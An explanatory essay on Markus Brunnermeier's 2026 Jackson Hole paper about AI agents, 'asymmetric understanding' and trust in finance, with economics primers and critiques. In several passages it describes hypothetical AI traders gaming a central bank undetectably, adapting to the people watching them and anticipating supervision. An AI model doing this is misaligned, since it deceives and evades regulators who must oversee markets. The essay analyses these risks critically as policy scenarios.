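# Brunnermeier's Jackson Hole paper on AI, understanding and trust in finance

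## The paper and the meeting where it was presented

Markus Brunnermeier's *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) is about what could happen to financial markets and central banks if AI systems came to understand people better than people understand AI systems. Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton University, presented it on Saturday 29 August 2026 in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, at the symposium that the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City holds there every August. The Kansas City bank is one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

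The symposium ran from 27 to 29 August, and its theme was "Financial Innovation: Implications for Payments and Policy" (Kansas City Fed, 2026). Most of the speakers dealt with payments and banking. They discussed the trading of financial claims as entries on shared digital ledgers, and stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to hold them at the value of a currency, usually the dollar. Brunnermeier's paper was the last of four. The programme lists it under the heading "Financing Innovation", although he says almost nothing about how innovators raise money.

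Brunnermeier directs Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. Parts of the paper grow out of his earlier work, including a 2015 lecture on financial dominance, the situation in which fear of a financial crisis stops a central bank from setting the interest rate it otherwise would. His discussant, the economist who responds to a paper from the stage, was Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago. Rajan is a former governor of the Reserve Bank of India, and at the same meeting he gave an interview on bond markets and government debt, the Hoover Institution's *Can Central Banks Rescue Us From High Interest Rates And Rising Debt?*

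Central bankers listen to papers given at Jackson Hole largely because of who else attends. In a description reprinted by investingLive, the Kansas City Fed says the symposium typically draws around 120 people, including central bankers, academics, journalists, government officials and financial industry leaders. The bank has sponsored the symposium since 1978 and has held it at Jackson Lake Lodge since 1982. The usual story, as the asset manager Mellon retells it, is that the symposium became famous because Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, loved fly fishing and signed up at once, which drew other policymakers and then the press. In 2026 the speakers included the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves as a bank for central banks.

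Rajan had given his own warning at Jackson Hole in 2005, when he presented "Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?" at a symposium on the legacy of the Fed chairman Alan Greenspan. The high, unseen risks he described materialized in the 2008 crisis, as Agrawal recalled in *Revisiting Jackson Hole lessons on finance* (2025). Brunnermeier cites the 2005 paper to support the point that risk moves out of banks and into parts of the financial system where regulators see less. Rajan's accurate warning helps explain why this audience would give time to a speculative paper, though it isn't evidence that Brunnermeier's warning will also come true.

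### The text and its thesis

The title page is labelled "Working outline v014a", and parts of the text read like an outline. The paper runs to 36 pages with an annex and references. Brunnermeier argues almost entirely in words, with two diagrams and one formal condition in a footnote. He analyses no data and solves no model. He thanks Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, among others, for comments. Princeton's economics department lists the text as a working paper of August 2026.

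Finance produces promises, and Brunnermeier argues that people trust promises from strangers because auditors, courts, supervisors and other institutions let them rely on experts whose work they could not check themselves. Those institutions suit a world in which one person knows facts that another lacks but both describe the world in the same terms. He argues that people and AI agents may not share those terms, because the agents learn how people think from what people have written, while people may be unable to translate an agent's way of deciding into their own ideas. He calls this asymmetric understanding. If such agents traded on a large scale, people would find it harder to infer from prices what other traders know, and markets would become more erratic. The agents could also anticipate central banks better than central banks could anticipate them. He proposes keeping separate markets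 where people can still trade if AI trading fails, giving central banks simpler and blunter rules, and ending the deliberate vagueness about when a central bank will step in.

Brunnermeier calls his discussion of policy "a first step in sketching, in a speculative way" what such an adverse scenario might require. He thinks the advantages of AI for finance probably outweigh the risks. AI could check thousands of laws and rulings against one another, bring personal financial advice to people who are not rich, and improve fraud detection. It could also give central banks better estimates of the current state of the economy. He concentrates on the bad case because he thinks preparing for it would let society enjoy the good one.

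His wording is not always so careful. In the abstract he writes without qualification that AI "disrupts the trust arrangement", but in the conclusion he places the same problem in a "tail scenario", one that is unlikely but very damaging. He gives no probability for it. The conditional version is the one to judge him by. Some of his proposals, especially separate markets, would make finance less efficient in ordinary times, and he argues that protection in a crisis justifies the loss.

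### Reception

Ann Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, called the talk a plea for urgent action and opened her report with its strangest images, such as a Fed that holds one news conference for humans and another for machines. She reported Brunnermeier as arguing that AI would soon be able to predict with near certainty what central bankers will do, before they know it themselves. His written text doesn't go that far. It sets no date and treats the whole contest as a scenario. Crosman's report in the trade paper American Banker also emphasized the dark side in its headline, *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* (2026).

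The policymakers were calmer. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, told Reuters that papers which "help frame stark alternatives can facilitate a robust conversation". Her remark was friendly but did not endorse any of the proposals. According to Saphir, Collins and other central bankers at the meeting were more concerned with the near-term effects of AI. Much of the talk was about other subjects, including the Treasury's purchases of its own debt. Rajan, in his slides for the *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, called Brunnermeier's work a "timely big picture paper" and concluded that policy changes would need more experience and debate.

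Kartik Athreya, research director of the New York Fed, also took part in the meeting, but he wrote about payments, blockchains and stablecoins in Liberty Street Economics' *Jackson Hole* (2026) and did not mention AI. The Kansas City Fed, which hosted the meeting, included AI alongside stablecoins and tokenisation in the summary of its own review, *Jackson Hole Economic Symposium Explored Innovation in Financial Markets*. Central bankers had already discussed AI trading, and Brunnermeier added the claim about understanding. In May, the panel at the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) had discussed whether traders who rely on the same models might all move in the same direction.

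Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had been more hopeful about AI in his keynote the day before, *In Our Time* (2026). He spoke of "a hinge point in history" and a rising potential for much higher growth, and described AI as possibly a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital. He asked whether AI would raise productivity permanently, how it would affect jobs, and who would end up with the profits. His questions did not cover AI as a trader dealing with the Fed. His views and Brunnermeier's are compatible, because AI could raise output as much as Warsh hopes and still make markets harder for a central bank to interpret.

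### Terms from economics

Brunnermeier wrote for economists and assumed his readers knew most of their vocabulary. His argument depends on a few terms that are easier to understand in settings outside finance.

Asymmetric information means that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car may know that the gearbox slips when the buyer doesn't. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this can ruin a market. Suppose half the cars for sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are bad and worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $7,000. If the owners of sound cars want at least $8,000, they won't sell. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to $4,000. Inspections and warranties can prevent much of this because the buyer, the seller and the mechanic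 all mean the same thing by a slipping gearbox.

A principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) who has different interests and whose work is hard to observe. For example, a builder may work slowly if paid by the day, or skimp on plaster if paid a fixed price. The standard remedies are for the homeowner to watch the builder or tie the pay to the result. Both work only if the homeowner can understand what an inspection finds.

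Moral hazard is the temptation to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. A cyclist with full theft insurance buys a cheaper lock. Banks face the same temptation if they expect the central bank to lend to them in a crisis, since their owners keep the gains from risky bets and can leave some of the losses to the public. A central bank can announce in advance that it will not help, but in a crisis its officials have to decide quickly, and they often cannot tell whether a bank is short of cash or owes more than it owns. Brunnermeier cites 2008 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 as cases in which the authorities stepped in, and concludes that a promise to stay out is not credible.

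A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a manager tells two colleagues separately that lunch has moved from noon to one o'clock. Both know the new time, but neither knows that the other knows, so one of them may still turn up at noon to avoid leaving the other alone. If the manager tells them together, the new time becomes common knowledge. Economists usually assume in their models that everyone's basic picture of the situation is common knowledge, even where people hold different private facts.

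A reaction function is the rule by which a party responds to events and to the moves of others. A petrol station that always matches the price across the road has one, and a rival who has noticed it gains little from a price cut. For a central bank the rule connects the interest rate to the state of the economy. The economist John Taylor proposed a well-known version in 1993:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

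Here i is the interest rate in per cent, π is inflation, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. When output is at that level, the rule gives an interest rate of 5.5 per cent if inflation is 3 per cent, and 7 per cent if inflation is 4 per cent. A trader who knew that a central bank followed this rule, and who had a good forecast of inflation, could work out the next rate decision in advance.

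In his keynote, Warsh declined to commit to an explicit reaction function. He thinks economists do not know enough to rely on a simple formula, and that the factors that matter most change over time. He still has a reaction function in the broader sense, because he will respond to inflation in some way, and traders will study his record to find out how. Brunnermeier worries that AI could make such study far more effective, while the market's rule for responding to the Fed becomes harder to discover.

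### Two kinds of AI agent

Brunnermeier uses "AI agent" to mean an AI system of any design that acts with delegated authority. The term describes a role, like "broker". He has two designs in mind, and both usually contain a neural network, which is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data rather than one that a programmer has written by hand.

An agent of the first design runs on a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of human text. Developers give the model tools and instructions. A woman close to retirement might tell such an agent to move her savings gradually into safer funds, without having to state her wishes as a number. The agent would read the funds' documents, compare their fees and place the orders. Its behaviour would depend on the text it had learned from, its later training and the wording of her request.

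A Q-learning trader, by contrast, maximises an explicit score, such as profit, through trial and error. The method is easier to see at an ice-cream stall where a program chooses each morning between a price of $2 and a price of $3. For every pairing of a situation (a hot day or a cold one) with a price, the program stores an estimate, Q, of the profit to expect. In the evening it corrects the estimate it has just tested:

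new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action (the price), and r is the day's profit. The max term is the best estimate available in the next situation, s′, and γ sets how much that future profit counts. The number α sets how far one day's result moves the estimate. Suppose the program's estimate for charging $3 on a hot day was $50, and the actual profit was $70. With α at 0.1 and γ at zero, so that only today counts, the new estimate is $52. The program doesn't store any reason why people buy ice cream. On most days it picks the price with the higher estimate, and now and then it tries the other in case the estimate is wrong.

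The two designs support different parts of Brunnermeier's argument. He thinks AI can read people well mainly because language models have learned from human writing, which Q-learning traders have not. He writes that non-alignment, a system's failure to behave reliably as its developers and users intend, arises most naturally in systems that maximise an explicit objective, because their designers may leave something they care about out of that objective. An experiment with Q-learning traders is therefore weak evidence about agents built on language models, and vice versa.

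## What the paper means by understanding, and by sharing it

Brunnermeier says that AI agents might understand people better than people understand them, so he needs a definition of "understand" that fits both. He defines understanding in relation to a particular question. A person or machine has it when adding correct, deeper detail to its representation of the world, or mental map, would not change its answer to that question, however much detail was added. By deeper detail he means what economists call a microfoundation, which explains a total, such as a country's spending, in terms of the choices of the people behind it. This definition does not depend on consciousness or the feeling of having grasped something.

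By this standard, people can understand a great deal while ignoring most of the details. Brunnermeier notes that people can understand aggregate human behaviour without modelling 80 billion neurons in each of 8 billion people. He compares this kind of understanding to an effective theory in physics, which works at a coarse scale because the finer detail makes no difference there. An engineer, for example, can calculate how fast water runs through a pipe without following the molecules. He thinks centuries of experience have taught people how much detail they need to answer questions about human behaviour, but nobody has that experience with AI agents.

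### The definition as a formula

A footnote gives the exact version. A question fixes a quantity to be found, *a*, and a class of interventions, *I*, under which the answer has to hold. An intervention might be a new law or a new rule for setting interest rates. The question also fixes a tolerance, ε, which is the largest gap between two answers that still count as the same. A representation M amounts to understanding if, for every correct refinement M′ and every intervention i in the class *I*,

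‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

Here i is an intervention, not the interest rate as in the Taylor rule. a(M, i) is the answer from M if i happens, and a(M′, i) is the answer from the more detailed version. The double bars denote the distance between the two answers, which for single numbers is the difference without its sign.

For Brunnermeier, a representation has at least three elements. It needs a vocabulary for the possible states of the world and the possible actions, and an account of how states change and what actions do to them. It also needs compressed categories that group similar situations, because there are far too many states to go through one by one. In the board game Go, a human expert and a computer use the same vocabulary and rules but rely on different patterns to sort positions into good and bad.

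Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of deposits and estimates from its records that 2 per cent of them leave for each percentage point by which rivals' interest rates exceed its own. An economist then builds a more detailed model of the customers. Someone with $10,000 in the bank would gain $100 a year from a rate one point higher, and most such customers do not think $100 is worth an afternoon of filling in forms. This model also gives 2 per cent today, but it predicts 20 per cent once software moves deposits automatically, because customers will no longer have to fill in the forms. Suppose also that the more detailed model is correct and the bank's tolerance is one percentage point.

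Suppose the bank asks how much money will leave next year if rivals pay one point more and customers still move money by hand. Both models give 2 per cent, so the bank understands that question. Then a regulator proposes to make banks open their accounts to the software, and the bank asks how much would leave under that rule. Its estimate is still 2 per cent, but the finer model gives 20, and the gap of 18 points is far outside the tolerance. The bank therefore does not understand the policy question, even though its records contain no mistake, and it would prepare for withdrawals of $200 million when it would face $2 billion.

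With a tolerance of 20 points, the bank would have passed on both questions. Almost any representation counts as understanding something if the question is loose enough, so a claim that one party understands more than another means little unless it specifies the question, the interventions and the tolerance.

### The Lucas critique

The bank faces the problem described by the Lucas critique, which holds that relationships estimated under one policy can shift when the policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about the large statistical models that economists then used to advise governments. He accepted that these models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no reason to trust their predictions of a new policy's effects.

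One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of output and employment to be high when inflation is high. Sellers in his model see the price of their own goods rise but cannot tell at once whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

output above trend = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent for so long that sellers expect it. In a year when inflation reaches 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above trend. A statistician would find a dependable relationship in such data, and a government might conclude that permanent inflation of 4 per cent would keep output 1 per cent above trend. But once sellers expect 4 per cent, the gain disappears. The value of b may also change. If general inflation becomes more erratic, sellers learn that a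 rise in their own price is a poor guide to demand for their goods, and they respond to it less.

Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, trace the problem to the 1930s, when Ragnar Frisch objected that Jan Tinbergen's equations lacked "autonomy", meaning that they might no longer hold after a change elsewhere in the economy. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, credits Leonid Hurwicz with the idea, in 1962, of tying the answer to a stated class of interventions, and adds that a structural relationship needs to hold only under the interventions in its class.

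Professional models can fail in the same way as the bank's estimate. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) corrects the figures in a published case with two models of the economy, one of which includes firms that need working capital. The models fit the data equally well under the existing interest-rate policy, so no amount of data from that policy could distinguish them. But they give different results if the central bank stops responding to output.

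The usual remedy is to build the model up from people's objectives and constraints, in the hope that these don't change when policy does. Lucas added the condition that outside observers can predict how people will respond only when there is some confidence that both "share a common view" of the shocks they must forecast. Brunnermeier goes further, arguing that an economist who did not share a representation with the people in her model would not recognise the stable level of detail if she reached it. He therefore thinks the critique "bites twice" with AI agents, because they adapt to announced policies faster and more thoroughly than people do, which makes estimated relationships less stable, and because their objectives lie in learned numbers that nobody can translate into an economist's terms. The point about speed is plausible, but he offers no measurements for it.

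Brunnermeier may also overstate how much depends on translation. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) proved that in a broad family of models an economist can predict the effects of a new interest-rate rule without knowing the equations governing private behaviour. She measures how the economy responded to past surprises, including news about future rates, and combines those responses to reproduce the path of rates the new rule would bring. The method does not require her to know how traders think, so in principle it could work in a market full of AI agents.

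But the method works only if effects grow in proportion to the size of the policy change and people care only about the expected path of rates, not the reason for it. McKay and Wolf say that the second condition fails in models where the public looks to policy decisions for clues about what the policymaker knows. It would also fail if AI traders searched the Fed's decisions for such clues. The measured responses would also have to remain valid, which is doubtful if developers keep retraining the agents.

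Some economists rely instead on keeping policy changes small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that old estimates remain usable for modest changes because the public would take a long time to notice them. If Brunnermeier is right about speed, AI agents would notice sooner, and the old estimates would be usable for fewer changes.

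### Friedman and Woodward

Brunnermeier contrasts his definition with the "as if" models that Milton Friedman defended in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman's standard example, which Evonomics reprints, is an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots by assuming that he quickly calculates angles from formulas, even though he does not. Friedman held that the false assumption does no harm as long as the predictions are good.

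According to Brunnermeier, such models are meant only to predict, while understanding has to survive interventions. This is a little unfair to Friedman, who wrote that economics should yield correct predictions about "the consequences of any change in circumstances", a line quoted in *La metodología de Milton Friedman*. New software is a change in circumstances, so the bank's 2 per cent would fail his test too. The remaining difference is that Friedman compares a model's predictions with what happens, while Brunnermeier compares its answers with those of a more detailed model.

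The philosopher James Woodward is closer to Brunnermeier. In Woodward's account (1997), explaining something means showing how it would have differed if other things had been different. An explanatory relation must in principle support interventions and must stay stable as various other things change. The rate gap, for example, helps explain the bank's withdrawals because narrowing the gap would reduce them. Woodward's stability concerns changes in the world, whereas Brunnermeier also wants the answer to stay the same when someone adds to the description of the world.

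Whether this extra condition matters depends on what counts as a correct refinement. Suppose the regulator introduces the software together with a withdrawal fee, and the two effects cancel, so 2 per cent of deposits still leave. The bank's old estimate is then right about the new rule, but by luck. A refinement that adds the software and omits the fee gives 20 per cent, so the bank fails Definition 1. This seems right, because the bank knew nothing about either effect. But it depends on counting a true but incomplete addition as correct, and Brunnermeier does not say whether to do so. If only refinements that give the right answer count, any representation with the right answers will agree with them, and the definition requires nothing more than correct answers to what-if questions.

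### What the definition lets in

A sealed box would fully meet Brunnermeier's formula if it gave a figure for withdrawals under any rule the regulator might propose and every correct refinement confirmed its figures. Yet the box might be only a long table of answers, which would not show the bank why customers leave. Brunnermeier says that understanding is a map of states, causes and actions and goes deeper than prediction, but his formula tests only the answers. He remarks that "an erratic black box understands nothing", but by his definition a reliable one counts as understanding a good deal. He also sets aside the view of the philosopher Henk de Regt, who ties understanding to a scientist's skill in using a theory. That view would have given him the most obvious reason to exclude the box.

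This is probably an advantage for his purposes. A central bank facing an AI trader would worry about whether the trader can anticipate its decisions, even if the trader cannot explain them. The definition also makes broad claims about machines easier to assess. Brunnermeier's slides quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, on AI systems: "These things do understand." Under Definition 1, that is a separate claim for every question, and may be true for some questions and false for others. But the definition departs from what most people mean by understanding, since a teacher would not say that a pupil who had memorised every answer understood the subject.

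The word "correct" is harder to apply, because nobody has a list of all the correct refinements of a model and so nobody can check that an answer survives them all. Brunnermeier concedes this and calls his criterion "falsifiable rather than certifiable". One correct refinement that overturns the answer is enough to refute a claim to understand, but the claim can never be proved, however many refinements leave the answer unchanged. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and only then could they tell that the explanation didn't change their prescriptions.

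Refutation is also harder than he allows. Before the software arrives, the bank has one model that predicts 2 per cent and a finer one that predicts 20. The finer model could still be wrong, because the economist may have misjudged how many customers would trust a program with their savings. Someone has to show that it is right before using it to refute the other, and in this case that probably means waiting for the software or trying it on a few thousand accounts.

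### Shared and common understanding

Two parties have shared understanding when their representations are similar enough for each to interpret and evaluate the other's categories and causal claims. Brunnermeier gives the example of two bond traders who agree on what moves the yield curve, the pattern of interest rates across bonds of different maturities. When one mentions a rate hike, the other knows exactly which event she means. They still disagree about the central bank's next decision because they have seen different information or weigh it differently.

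Two traders can do business if they agree on what counts as a rate hike, even if they disagree on how likely it is. Suppose one puts the chance of a hike at 70 per cent and the other at 20. A contract that pays $100 if the hike comes is worth $70 to the first and $20 to the second, so they can trade it at $45. After the meeting, neither can dispute who won. If they meant different events by "hike", they could sign the same contract and each believe they had won. Brunnermeier notes that this can happen even between parties who recognise the same set of possible events, if they group those events in ways that do not translate from one to the other. An instruction to an agent to stop trading "in a panic" is useless if none of the categories the agent uses to sort market days corresponds to a panic.

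Common understanding also requires the shared understanding to be common knowledge, like the lunch hour announced to both colleagues together. Both traders might take "hike" to mean a rise in the central bank's main policy rate, while one suspects that the other means a different rate. They share an understanding, but the trader with the suspicion may still refuse the contract. Reading a definition aloud to both of them would remove the doubt. Once understanding is common, the parties are uncertain only about facts, which they can ask about, monitor or write into a contract.

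Shared understanding does not have to be correct. Two traders who hold the same false theory of inflation share an understanding in Brunnermeier's sense, although neither understands inflation by Definition 1. He therefore uses "understanding" in two senses, getting the answer right and being intelligible to someone else. He also sets no threshold for when two people's understandings are "similar enough" to count as shared.

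Rajan asked at Jackson Hole whether people are any more explainable than AI. Traders act on hunches they can't explain, and colleagues misjudge one another's motives. In Brunnermeier's slides, a shared representation lets each party model the other's reasoning and motives. People often fail to do that, which counts against the slides' account. The written definition requires less. A trader who sells on a hunch she can't explain can still meet it, because she means the same thing by a rate hike as the person who buys from her.

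## Asymmetric understanding and how it differs from asymmetric information

Suppose a woman who trades bonds for a pension fund sells mostly to a dealer that uses an AI agent to set its prices. If the agent knows that a large seller will arrive tomorrow and she doesn't, she faces asymmetric information. If someone told her, she would know what the news meant and sell today. She faces asymmetric understanding if the agent has learned how she trades but she doesn't understand how it sets prices. The agent can predict that she will accept a lower price near the end of the quarter, when her fund needs cash, and it would still predict her correctly if the fund moved its reporting date. She thinks the agent bids low when the dealer holds too many bonds, so she waits a day for a price 20 cents higher and gets one 20 cents lower. She could still be wrong about the agent's next bid after studying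 all its past bids.

Brunnermeier would call this asymmetric understanding. His Definition 2 has two requirements, both relative to a class of questions. First, one party must understand, in the sense of Definition 1, how the other will respond to the relevant situations and interventions, which means that no further correct detail would change its predictions. Second, the other party's best available representation of the first must fail that test, so that she systematically misreads it. On his slides, Brunnermeier wrote more simply that AI understands people's understanding, "but not vice versa".

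A trader can fail the test without misreading systematically, though Brunnermeier writes as if the two were the same. If her guesses about the agent's bids were too high one day and too low the next, she would still fail, but the agent would find it harder to exploit her. The pension fund's trader is wrong in the same direction every time she waits, and the agent can profit from that.

Brunnermeier rejects as too demanding a stricter definition, in which the stronger party understands everything the weaker one does and more. People have local and private knowledge that no training data contains. For example, the trader may know that her fund's largest client is about to leave, and so sell in a week when the agent expects her to hold. Definition 2 allows for this because the asymmetry can hold in ordinary weeks and fail in that one.

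The press has used "asymmetric understanding" more loosely. In her Reuters report, Saphir explained it in terms of AI's superior ability to process information. But an agent that only read the Fed's speeches faster than anyone else would have an information advantage that people could remove by reading the same speeches. Brunnermeier has kept using the term since the symposium, and interest.co.nz's *When machines understand more* includes his warning that asymmetric understanding could challenge the trust that financial markets depend on.

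### Why opacity is not enough

According to Brunnermeier, asymmetric understanding requires non-explainability, meaning that nobody can faithfully explain in human terms why a system decided as it did. If somebody could tell the trader, in terms she uses, how the agent sets its bids, she would correct her misreading of it and stop waiting for better prices.

A system can be opaque without understanding anything. For example, a faulty trading program might buy and sell almost at random. It could still bankrupt its owner, but there would be no asymmetry of understanding, because nobody could predict its orders and it could not predict anyone else's.

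People can also rely on a system they can't explain if it behaves consistently, as doctors did with aspirin. Brunnermeier thinks this stops working once the system adapts to the people watching it. Suppose the trader stops trying to explain the agent's bids and just notices that they are highest on Tuesday mornings. Selling at that time helps her until the agent learns she is doing it and lowers its Tuesday bids.

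Two AI traders that cannot understand each other don't meet the definition either, since neither has the advantage. Brunnermeier calls this mutual non-understanding. The case is awkward for his later argument, because he describes AI traders' strategies as "mutually illegible" but also writes that traders with AI would understand the whole system, including themselves, better than the central bank does. If their strategies are illegible to one another, an agent might foresee a rate rise but not how the other agents will trade on it. The agent could still be less ignorant than the central bank, but Definition 2 requires the stronger party to get the answers right.

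### Move 37

Brunnermeier takes his main example from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played a match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. According to Brunnermeier, AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. They saw its value only later, and it contributed materially to AlphaGo's win. He argues that both requirements of Definition 2 were met when AlphaGo played the move. AlphaGo understood the game, because its valuation of the move proved robust, and the experts' best representation led them to misread the move.

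The commentators did misread AlphaGo. But Definition 2 requires the stronger party to understand its counterpart's responses, and Brunnermeier's evidence is that AlphaGo understood the game. A player can find the best move without knowing who the opponent is. AlphaGo first learned from experts' games, so it may have had some idea of how people reply, but Brunnermeier gives no evidence that it could predict Lee's replies. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. DeepMind gave it the rules and a method of learning by playing against itself, and after three days it had surpassed the earlier system.

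AlphaGo's Move 37 is a good example of experts failing to understand a machine's decision, but it is almost no evidence that machines can predict what experts will do. That ability matters in finance because a trader's profit often depends on what a particular seller or committee will do.

Brunnermeier says that the asymmetry disappeared once commentators understood the move's logic. This is true only of judging how good the move was. Explaining one move does not tell anybody what the program will play next, and the experts may have been no better able to predict that than before. A central bank could likewise explain every past surprise and still be unprepared for the next.

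### One step deeper

In models of level-k thinking, players reason to different depths. Suppose everyone in a large group names a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Anna assumes the others will choose at random, so she expects an average of 50 and says 33. Ben assumes the others will reason as Anna did, so he says 22. He predicted Anna's reasoning correctly, but she wrongly assumed he would choose at random.

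Brunnermeier accepts that this case meets both requirements of Definition 2, and even the stricter version he dropped. But he calls it "asymmetric thinking under symmetric understanding", because both players know the same game and could follow the same steps, but one has gone further. In a footnote, he compares thinking to tracing a route on a map, and understanding to having the right map.

His position is inconsistent, because Ben can explain his choice in a sentence. If the case meets Definition 2, then asymmetric understanding does not require non-explainability. One fix would be to read "best available representation" as the best one the weaker player could build from ideas she already has, given unlimited time. Anna could then work out for herself that Ben would say 22, and the case would no longer meet the definition.

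With this repair, however, Move 37 might not meet it either, because the experts also worked the move out eventually. Brunnermeier thinks they lacked the ideas. If AlphaGo had merely reasoned a few steps deeper along familiar lines, he thinks, they would have recognised the logic as soon as they traced it. He does not describe how they came to understand the move, but he notes that Go players became better and more inventive after AlphaGo's victory, which suggests they learned some new ideas from it.

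### Related ideas in economics

Brunnermeier describes his comparisons with existing theory as exploratory. In the principal-agent problem of the homeowner and her builder, she cannot see his effort or his type, meaning how careful he is. With an AI agent, Brunnermeier argues, she cannot see the decision rule itself and may be unable to interpret what an inspection finds.

The principal cannot rely on asking the agent either. According to the revelation principle, a standard result, whatever a principal can achieve with some contract, she can also achieve with one under which the agent does best by reporting his type truthfully. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy that leaves the driver to pay the first $2,000 of any damage, and an expensive one that leaves him only the first $200. If the insurer sets the prices well, careful drivers choose the cheap policy, which reveals their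 type. Brunnermeier argues that an AI agent has no type to reveal, and that its explanations of its choices come from the same opaque process as the choices. An economist could reply that a decision rule is just a very complicated type. The theorem would then still apply, but the principal would have to write a menu of contracts covering rules that nobody can describe.

Models of unawareness come closer to his idea. They deal with possibilities that a person has not thought of at all, rather than ones she considers unlikely. For example, the pension fund might forbid its AI agent to put more than 10 per cent of the fund's money into any one company's shares, without thinking of contracts whose value follows those shares. In some existing models the principal foresees possibilities that the agent has missed, whereas with AI the principal would be the one who misses them. These models do not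 by themselves assume that the agent is better at predicting people. An agent could find the gap in the fund's rule without knowing how the fund's managers would react.

The economist Ran Spiegler models people who have wrong ideas about what causes what. Suppose investment funds advertise more after good years. An investor sees advertising and high returns together, concludes that advertised funds will do better, and puts her money into them. The fund company can predict her mistake and profit from it. Brunnermeier thinks such models involve no failure of translation, because the investor and the company both think in terms of advertising and returns, and the company could explain her mistake to her in one sentence.

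The difficulty of translation is also why Brunnermeier doubts the usual answer to the Lucas critique, which is to model people's motives. An economist who wants to know how savers would react to a new tax can assume that they want a steady standard of living in old age, because she wants that herself. She has no such insight into AI agents, and their behaviour may also change with their instructions, retraining, the setting in which a firm uses them, and whether they anticipate supervision.

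Knowing an AI system's written objective may not help an economist predict what it will do. Brunnermeier imagines developers training a system to earn high returns for the risk it takes, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-dated bonds earned such returns throughout the period, so the system may have learned simply to hold them. If so, an economist who assumed that it sought high returns would explain its past trades well, but wrongly predict that it would sell when rates began to rise.

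The argument is weaker where firms keep only the systems that make money. Owners would eventually switch off a system that kept holding losing bonds, so the economist might predict the remaining systems fairly well by assuming that they seek profit. She could still be badly wrong in the week when rates rose, which is when a central bank would most need her forecast. Brunnermeier thinks she can learn something by testing how agents respond to different inputs and by stress-testing many systems and versions.

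### In principle or in practice

In his introduction, Brunnermeier writes that the weaker party cannot, "even in principle", interpret the other's decision rule in the concepts she has. When he explains Definition 2, he requires only that the rule remain non-explainable "in practice" while the misreading lasts. The two statements are compatible if she could interpret the rule after learning new concepts. But he also writes in the introduction that the two sides cannot even communicate the relevant concepts to each other. Move 37 counts against this, because people came to understand the idea behind it by studying AlphaGo's play.

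The choice between the two versions affects how new the concept is. If translation only has to fail in practice, the investor who trusts advertised funds meets Definition 2 until somebody corrects her, and the term covers much that economists already study. If translation must be impossible even in principle, the concept is new, but Brunnermeier gives no clear example of it.

Most of the harm Brunnermeier fears for finance requires only the weaker version. A central bank with one weekend to decide whether to rescue a bank cannot base that decision on an explanation that arrives three months later. He says that central banks would recognise such traps "only ex post" (after the event). But he also says that gaming of the central bank "cannot be detected, even ex post", which requires the stronger version. If investigators can reconstruct a trap within a few months, courts can punish the firms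 behind it and other central banks can learn from it, but if nobody ever can, the authorities need rules that work without an explanation.

His conclusions also differ in whether AI agents have to be good at reading people.

| Conclusion | Must AI agents read people well? | How long must people fail to read the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Traders cannot infer from a price what others know | No | Until they have traded |
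| AI traders manoeuvre a central bank into a rescue | Yes | Until the rescue |
| Nobody finds out that traders gamed the central bank | Yes | Permanently |
| People lose confidence in scientific explanation | No | For many years |

Prices could become unreadable even if AI traders knew nothing about people, as long as enough trading followed rules people could not interpret. Evidence that language models can predict human behaviour would therefore do little to support that conclusion, though it would be directly relevant to Brunnermeier's argument about central banks.

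### Rajan's objections

Rajan asked whether people are any more explainable or better aligned than AI, and he listed the ways in which finance already copes with opacity and misalignment. It uses capital, collateral and margins to deal with opacity. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything, and a margin is a deposit that a trader puts up against possible losses. A lender who takes a $100 bond as collateral for a $90 loan doesn't need to know what the borrower is thinking. If the borrower fails to repay, the lender can sell the bond and recover the $90 unless the bond's price has fallen by more than 10%. The collateral would protect the lender in the same way if the borrower were an AI agent.

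Rajan listed supervision and "skin in the game", meaning that the decision-maker stands to lose from the decision, as safeguards against people who pursue their own interests at others' expense. To protect against AI that knows more than any person, he also pointed to limits on size and borrowing, and to competition among varied participants. On his slides, he said that the world is already complicated and asked whether asymmetric understanding would make it "qualitatively different".

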